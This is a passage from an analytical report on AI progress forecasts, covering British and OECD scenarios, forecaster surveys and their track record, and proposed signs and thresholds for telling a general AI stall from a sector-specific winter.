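These variants describe what AI can do but leave out funding. Digital-Only AI would cause a winter in robotics only if investors had paid for more than robots could deliver, as they probably have with humanoids. A sector can also have a winter while its technology improves, as happened with driverless cars in late 2022.

### The British government's scenarios

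The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published on June 15, 2026, updates scenarios the office first developed in 2023. For the original set, officials chose five major uncertainties, such as how capable and how safe AI would become, and defined two extreme outcomes for each. This gave 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five most informative. The 2026 version treats job losses as a sixth uncertainty.

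Its five scenarios follow three paths. In "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", progress slows and AI outperforms people at a minority of mental tasks. In "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", progress continues and AI matches most people at most mental tasks. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks. Like the OECD paper, the British one gives no probabilities for its scenarios.

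The British scenarios distinguish what AI can do from how widely it is used more clearly than the OECD's do. Progress slows equally in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, but few organizations adopt AI in Slow Burn, while widely available models spread quickly and cause considerable job losses in Open Frontier. A forecast of what AI can do in 2030 is therefore weak evidence of whether a given industry will be using it.

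The British scenarios also don't include a stall. The Government Office for Science states as a finding that AI's abilities will continue to increase, and adds that even after a large slowdown, companies could benefit from new ways of building AI into products. These might make a product more useful without improving the best models. The evidence for recent progress was much stronger by June 2026 than in October 2025, but it did not justify omitting a stall from scenarios meant to test policies against surprises.

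### What forecasters expect

In August 2025, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute published a small pilot study in which they asked eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters, how likely AI progress was to speed up sharply. Superforecasters earned the title by their accuracy in forecasting competitions, mostly about world politics.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. The forecasters estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, it would grow by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. When told to assume that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters raised their estimate to 18%, while the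 experts hardly changed theirs.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gave these figures a wide audience, but they come from only 18 people. They also look low after the events of 2026. Epoch AI's index of model abilities rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, and METR's estimate for the whole field implies that progress has sped up by about another 1.4 times since October 2025. Multiplying the two speed-ups gives a pace about 2.7 times that of 2022 to 2024. The AI Futures Project assumes in its model that each point on the index represents a constant multiple of training compute. If that is right, the field is already close to the threefold pace in the question, though the pace would have to last two full years to count.

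The institute's main survey, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025), is much larger. It began in June 2025 and has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. One of its early questions described three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slowest, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, but it rarely finds new solutions to hard problems. In the fastest, it does years of research in days or weeks.

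The institute first reported a 23% chance of the fastest scenario, then corrected its wording after criticism, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The average expert had predicted that, in 2030, 23% of the panel would choose the fastest scenario as the closest match and 28% would choose the slowest. These percentages are not the probabilities of the scenarios happening. None of the three options was a stall, so the question cannot show how likely the panel thought one was. The slowest option is also out of date in one respect because of the solutions to famous mathematical problems in 2026.

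Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, could put a direct price on a stall or an AI winter, but low prices on distant events are unreliable. If "AI winter by 2030" trades at 5 cents on the dollar, betting against it costs 95 cents and pays a dollar after three years if no winter comes. That is a return of about 1.7% a year, less than many savings accounts pay, so few people would bother to correct the price even if the true chance were 1%. The outcome of the bet would also depend on whether the market defined a winter by investment or by AI's abilities.

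LEAP's forecasts for driverless cars can be tested sooner. Aigazine reports that experts expected 20% of rideshare trips to be driverless by 2030. The superforecasters' median was 8%, and the figure for the United States at the end of 2024 was 0.27%. Waymo was then giving about 150,000 rides a week, which implies a market of roughly 56 million rides a week. Its 500,000 weekly rides in November 2026 would be about 0.9% of a market that size. Driverless rides would have to double about every 11 months to reach 20% by the end of 2030, or about every 16 months to reach 8%. Waymo's most recent doubling time was about 28 months, so for either forecast to come true, growth would have to speed up again or other companies would have to expand quickly.

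LEAP's forecasts for data centers are much more cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the results of the November and December 2025 survey. The median expert expected very large data centers to have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024, which is growth of about 17% a year. These figures include sites that do little AI work, but the power used by the world's AI chips roughly doubled in 2025, so the experts were in effect predicting a sharp slowdown in building.

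The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system on sale that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all useful desk tasks in every desk occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier. These figures imply about a 20% chance by 2039.

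The AI Futures Project expects something similar decades earlier. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated a 35% to 65% chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows development. They expect fully automated research in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up the AI.

Part of the gap comes from wording, since LEAP requires a product on sale at a capped price. LEAP also asked its question six months before METR reported on Anthropic, but neither difference fully explains a gap of more than twenty years. The two groups' main disagreement is whether AI can speed up its own development enough to overcome its remaining weaknesses.

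Lifland and colleagues used several methods, most of which gave dates in 2027. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty in the inputs. Extending Anthropic employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. Their full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched METR's finding. Much of the evidence behind these methods comes from one company over about a year, so their agreement is weaker support for these dates than it would be if the evidence were more varied.

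### How earlier forecasts turned out

Most earlier forecasts underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve. Some of the examples below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys and its 2022 tournament on long-term risks. Others come from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which compares 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own, with the results.

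| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 (asked in 2022) | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | Reached in July 2025 |
| AI solves a major open mathematical problem (asked in December 2024) | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Score on the hardest LiveCodeBench Pro programming problems in 2026 (asked in late 2025) | Experts 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed |
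| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 (asked in April and May 2026) | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 | 3.1 hours by May 8 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Share of work tasks done with AI at the end of 2025 | About 4% | 5.7% |

The errors varied widely in size. The median mathematics forecast, from a survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, was off by 28 years. The programming result was modest, since the model solved five of 15 problems. Forecasts of AI's use and effects were more accurate. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

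*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) evaluates forecasts by the 169 people in the 2022 tournament. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across 38 questions on many subjects that had been settled by mid-2025, but superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more. That pattern has since partly reversed: in spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. AI may have reached that mark already. METR's November figure for the length of tasks AI can complete with 50% success was about a working week. If the length at 80% success is still four to six times shorter, it would be seven to ten hours.

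People closer to AI development made better forecasts. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) collected predictions from 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the typical respondent as a junior AI professional who expected human-level AI by 2040. It finds that the median forecast was mostly right on tests related to AI research. Todd thinks the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, because what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

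*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, erred in the other direction, predicting progress that was too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first estimated that AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to 75%. By August the estimate was 70% to 90%. But METR's figures would now put AI's contribution to its own progress five months ahead of the scenario.

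The AI Futures Project has moved its dates both later and earlier within a year. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous models had. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The November forecasts moved forward again. Frequent revision is reasonable when the evidence changes this fast, but it is also a reason not to treat the latest date as settled.

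Most of the misses in the table reflect the same burst of progress since 2024, so they are not independent evidence that forecasts for 2030 are also too slow. Todd attributes his own errors to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster pace would last, which led him to forecast something between the old trend and the new one. That single mistake would make a forecaster wrong on nearly every question at the same time. Forecasters were slow to believe that progress had sped up, and they could be just as slow to notice a slowdown.

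### What a fast 2026 rules out

The OECD's scenario of a stall beginning in 2025 was already out of date when it was published in February 2026. In it, the software time horizon stops at four hours, but METR's estimate for that month was 12 hours.

"Progress slows" is also less likely as a description of the whole period. It puts the horizon at two days in mid-2030, which means 48 hours because the scenario's doublings only add up with 24-hour days. METR's November figure is already about 40 hours, though METR has changed its tasks since the OECD's calculation. "Progress continues" puts the horizon at 24 days, or 576 hours, which is 3.8 doublings above METR's figure. AI would reach that around the start of 2028 if the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, and in early 2029 if it went back to doubling every seven months.

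Evidence on the other abilities has changed much less. "Progress accelerates" requires human-level memory and social skills as well as problem solving, and models in ordinary use still do not learn from their work. Robots fail at most household tasks, which is closer to what the slower scenarios describe. The year's evidence therefore makes Digital-Only AI and Forgetful AI look more plausible, as well as "Progress accelerates".

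None of this rules out a stall that begins in 2027 or later. The OECD defines its scenarios mostly by what AI can do in 2030, rather than by when progress stops. If the horizon stayed at 40 hours, AI in mid-2030 would be roughly where the "progress slows" scenario puts it, after more than three years without any gain. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months until the end of 2028 and then stopped growing, it would reach nearly 5,000 hours. The OECD would count that as continued or accelerating progress, even though progress had stalled in 2029. Hobbs and colleagues themselves mention such a path, with rapid gains until 2027 followed by a plateau.

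The recent pace of AI progress is a good reason to expect gains in 2027, but rapid progress can come just before a plateau. Airliner speeds levelled off after the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958. It flew at nearly 500 knots, up from about 300 for the propeller airliners of the early 1950s. If that trend had continued, most passengers would have been flying faster than sound by the 1970s. Concorde did fly at twice the speed of sound from 1976, but it used so much fuel, and so few passengers would pay for the extra speed, that airlines operated only 14 of them.

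## Signs that would tell a general stall from a sector winter

A stall in AI could go unrecognized for some time, just as engineers were still designing supersonic airliners years after airliner speeds had levelled off. Bad news about AI in 2027 could have at least five explanations. The best systems may have stopped improving (a general stall). One area of use may have disappointed its customers while the rest advanced (a sector winter). Investors may have pulled out (a funding crash). Governments or companies may have chosen to hold development back (a deliberate slowdown). Or the tests may be too easy or too noisy to show continuing gains (worn-out tests).

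The table lists each explanation's predictions. These are inferences, and two explanations can be true at once, since a funding crash can cause a stall.

| Sign | General stall | Sector winter | Funding crash | Deliberate slowdown | Worn-out tests | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | Flat | Rising | Slower growth, after a delay | Flat, at least in public | Flat or erratic | Only partly |
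| Fresh tests | Flat | Rising in most fields | Slower growth, after a delay | Flat, at least in public | Rising | Yes, for worn-out tests |
| Unrelated fields | Most go flat together | One falls behind | All slow together | Most go flat together | Flat only on old tests | Yes, for a sector winter |
| Research compute | Still growing at first | Growing | Stops growing or shrinks | Held below what developers could afford | Growing | Yes, for a crash or a deliberate slowdown |
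| Price of a fixed level of ability | Falls, perhaps more slowly | Falls | Falls fast in a glut, or rises as discounts end | Falls | Falls | Poorly |
| Funding by sector | Falls everywhere, but late | Falls in one sector | Falls everywhere, and first | Mostly holds up | No change | Yes, if the timing is clear |
| Deployment by sector | Keeps spreading | Shrinks or stops in one sector | Weak vendors close, use continues | Keeps spreading | Keeps spreading | Yes, for a sector winter |
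| Share prices | Fall | Fall, sometimes beyond the sector | Fall | Probably fall | May fall | No |

### One field or most of them

The main sign of a general stall is that gains stop within the same year in unrelated fields, such as programming, paid office work, image reading and robotics. In a sector winter, one field falls behind while the others keep improving. That field may fall behind only in funding and customers while its technology still improves, as driverless-car technology did in late 2022, so funding and deployment are better signs of a sector winter than test scores.

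The fields compared have to differ in how developers train AI for them, as well as in subject. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change of pace in four measures: its own capabilities index, METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics score and WeirdML, a test in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a certain date, checked which best predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. Progress on three of the measures sped up when reasoning models arrived, and the trend for those models was two to three times as steep as for other models. WeirdML showed no change, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

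The three measures that sped up cover mostly programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. If reinforcement learning stopped producing gains, progress in programming, mathematics and cybersecurity could flatten at the same time. Anyone who followed only those three fields would mistake one method's failure for a general stall.

Tracking more fields makes this mistake less likely. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities over past year* found rapid gains in research-level mathematics, programming by agents, visual understanding and common-sense reasoning in the year to mid-2025, so a year without progress in most of these fields would be a clear break.

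If most fields stopped improving at the same time, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation, but that wouldn't prove a general stall. Suppose each of six fields has a 20% chance of showing no gain in any half-year for reasons of its own, such as a lack of interest among developers. If the fields were independent, at least four would be flat together only about 1.7% of the time. They aren't independent, though, because most of their tests measure the same few models, so half a year without a major release would flatten nearly all of them at once.

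### Compute, prices and share prices

When most fields flatten together, the next thing to check is research compute. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) suggests checking, when progress suddenly accelerates, whether training or experimental compute broke from its trend at the same time, in which case compute may be the cause. The same reasoning works for a slowdown. If scores flatten while developers are still adding compute as fast as before, the methods are probably failing. If compute had already stopped growing, the cause is more likely a shortage of money or chips, or a decision to hold back.

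The order of events also helps distinguish a funding crash from a stall. In a crash, investment falls first, then research compute, and the gains in ability shrink last. In a stall, the gains stop first and investors leave afterward. A deliberate slowdown should come with a law, an agreement or a public promise, and developers would be using less compute than they could afford.

Prices are a weaker guide, because they could keep falling quickly while the best models stood still. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate that the price of reaching a fixed test score has fallen five- to tenfold a year since 2023, and another of thirteenfold. Better chips account for only about 1.5-fold a year, and the rest comes from better methods, more efficient service and competition. A slowdown to about 1.5-fold a year would suggest that researchers had run out of ways to make models cheaper as well as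 better. But a price war could keep prices falling quickly even if that had happened, and the end of a price war could slow the fall even if it hadn't.

Share prices would probably fall under nearly all five explanations, and they also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as rising interest rates. Expert opinion is not a much better sign. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that opinion about AI agents reversed within about two months at the end of 2025, during the research for the article.

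### How long it takes to notice a slowdown

The time horizon gives the clearest estimate of how long detection takes, because it has a steady trend to depart from. Suppose the doubling time lengthens from 3.6 months to 12. After *t* months, the horizon is below its old trend by a factor of

2^(*t*/3.6 − *t*/12)

This comes to about 2.2 after six months and 5 after a year. The table adds a milder slowdown and a complete stop.

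| Months after the change | Doubling time rises to 7.2 months | Doubling time rises to 12 months | Growth stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 times below trend | 1.5 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 | 1.8 times | 2.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 | 3.2 times | 5.0 times | 10 times |

A single reading can easily be wrong by as much as the six-month figures. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the choice of tasks alone often creates uncertainty of a factor of two in either direction. METR's interval for one 2026 model ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, a factor of about 2.5 on either side of the middle.

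To be nearly sure of catching a slowdown with one reading, an observer needs a shortfall large enough to show even when the reading is too high. If readings can err by a factor of two, the true shortfall has to be a factor of about four (2 × 2), because a reading that is twice too high would still fall at the edge of what the old trend allows. If growth slows to a 12-month doubling time, the shortfall reaches four after ten months. If readings can err by a factor of 2.5, detection takes about 14 months. A complete stop would take seven to ten months to detect this reliably, depending on which error applies.

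More measurements shorten the wait, but by less than one might hope, because all the models attempt the same tasks. An error that affects every task equally cancels out in comparisons between old and new models, but an error in the longest tasks does not, because it mainly affects the newest models' results. METR relies on guesses at length for most of its longest tasks, and it estimates that 80% of all its guesses at task length are within a factor of four of the true length.

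The measured 50% horizon can fall when a model improves. METR recalculated the results of Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to nine, because the fitted curve became much steeper without those easy failures. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. If developers spend 2027 making agents more dependable on short tasks, the 50% horizon could flatten for this reason alone, so tracking both horizons is safer.

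Combining many tests may reveal a change sooner. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method behind Epoch AI's capabilities index, simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of progress and detected it about three months after it began. A complete stop would depart from the old trend just as fast, in the opposite direction, so it might be detected about as quickly. If the doubling time rose from 3.6 to 12 months, growth would slow by 70%, and detection might take a little over four months.

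That is a best case, since the simulation assumed that tests would keep getting harder at a steady rate. Detection took much longer the last time the pace actually changed. OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024. Six months later, in March 2025, METR suggested that progress might have sped up, but only six data points supported this, according to *METR Time Horizons*. METR's larger test confirmed the faster pace in January 2026, sixteen months after the release, and Epoch AI's check followed in April. A slowdown that began in early 2027 would probably take about as long to confirm, although there are more models to test now.

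### What outsiders cannot see

Companies do not release their best models immediately, and a change in how long they wait can look like a change in progress. Suppose developers had been releasing models two months after finishing them and began to wait six. The public record would show four extra months without gains, even though progress inside the companies had not slowed. At the present pace, that is long enough for the time horizon to more than double.

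If public AI progress appears to stall, only an evaluator with access to unreleased models can rule out that labs are keeping better ones secret. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between March and June. The aim was to study the risk of agents running without human knowledge, but regular access of this kind would also be the best protection against mistaking secrecy for a stall.

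Access does not guarantee that the public learns much. Anthropic redacted parts of the autumn assessment, for example, although METR could still disclose which conclusions depended on them. METR also noted that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything would not have settled the matter. Naam wants companies to compete to publish data on how their own staff use AI, as OpenAI has begun to do. Such data would be especially useful in a suspected stall, because it comes from real work and does not depend on when a company releases a model.

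The public measurements also have gaps. METR takes at least one to two weeks to test a model, and it warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models. In the spring it had no results for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it added no models between February 20 and April 10.

Progress at the frontier also comes in steps. Cotra notes that Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for Opus 4.5, which came out only two and a half months earlier. A flat stretch after a jump of that size is normal. Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, shows the best score on Epoch AI's scale rising from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. It also raises the question of whether the November jump was a one-off. If it was, the first months of 2027 may look flat even if the long-run pace has not changed.

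Globaia's chart used to rely on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but the index's fifth version re-scored only the newest models, so they could no longer be compared with those of 2023.

New tests solve part of this problem, but they are becoming expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* says that many academics were shocked in 2024 when a set of graduate-level science questions cost about $100,000 to make. Timing three people on each of 30 tasks that take 40 hours requires 3,600 hours of skilled work, or $360,000 at $100 an hour. If the horizon grows tenfold in a year, timing the next set as thoroughly would cost $3.6 million. Evaluators will probably rely more on guesses, which would make a slowdown harder to see just as it became more likely.

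### Thresholds for a stall and for a winter

Without thresholds fixed in advance, people can describe almost any quiet half-year as a stall or as a pause. Anthropic's safety policy offers a useful example in its threshold for AI-driven acceleration, which, as Cotra explains, specifies both the size of the change and its cause. Progress must be, or be expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. AI must also be a plausible cause, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

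The thresholds below apply the same idea to bad news. They are this report's own, and the exact numbers are judgment calls. They cover six fields: programming, mathematics, ordinary computer tasks, paid freelance projects, research judgment and physical tasks. A field counts as flat if no new model beats the previous best on a fresh test by more than the test's margin of error.

| Explanation | Threshold | December 2026 |
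|---|---|---|
| General stall | At least four of the six fields are flat for 12 months, and the time horizon grows less than 1.4-fold | Not met |
| General slowdown | The time horizon's doubling time at least doubles, measured over 12 months and at least four leading models | Not met |
| Sector winter | Funding in one sector is at least 50% below its peak and not recovering, and a leading company closes or withdraws its product, while at least four fields rise | Not met in driverless cars, medicine, robotics or office agents |
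| Funding crash | Combined capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft falls by half within a year | Not met |
| Deliberate slowdown | A binding rule or agreement delays stronger models by at least three months | Not met |
| Worn-out tests | The best model is within two points of the maximum score | Met by several tests, including the hardest tier of FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 |

At 1.4-fold growth per year, doubling takes about two years. A general stall requires flat results in four fields, so trouble in programming and mathematics alone would not count. Six months of flat results in four fields would be a reason for concern, but not yet a stall.

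The evidence from 2026 is far from the stall threshold. METR's time horizon was still growing at its fast pace in November, and the best systems made large gains in programming, mathematics, ordinary computer tasks and paid freelance projects. Progress in the other two fields, research judgment and physical tasks, is less clear. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff found none of the tests that models designed for them useful, and the spring results on household tasks can't be compared with a figure from a year earlier. Even if both fields were flat, four of the six rose.

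OpenAI's data on its own researchers' tasks comes closest to a warning. Between March and October, its agents' 80% horizon grew slowly, at a pace that would take well over a year and a half to double it. Similar results from several companies in 2027 would suggest that reliability had stalled while ability rose. But this is one company's data, and its agents' 50% horizon more than doubled in the same months.

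Medicine shows why the threshold requires that funding is not recovering. American digital health funding in 2025 was still about half its 2021 peak, but it had risen by about 40% in a year. In 2023 and 2024, after Babylon and Olive AI had collapsed, medicine would have met the threshold for a winter. Waymo's growth has slowed, but investors still fund it and it gives more rides than it did a year ago. Robotics funding reached a record in 2025. A winter there would probably show first in canceled or smaller funding rounds, since humanoid makers have few sales to lose.

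Some of these signs would appear sooner than others. Startups often announce funding rounds and closures within weeks, so a winter in robotics that began in January 2027 could be visible by the summer. If the best models stopped improving that same month, flat results in four fields could be an early warning in July, but the stall could not meet the 12-month threshold until January 2028.
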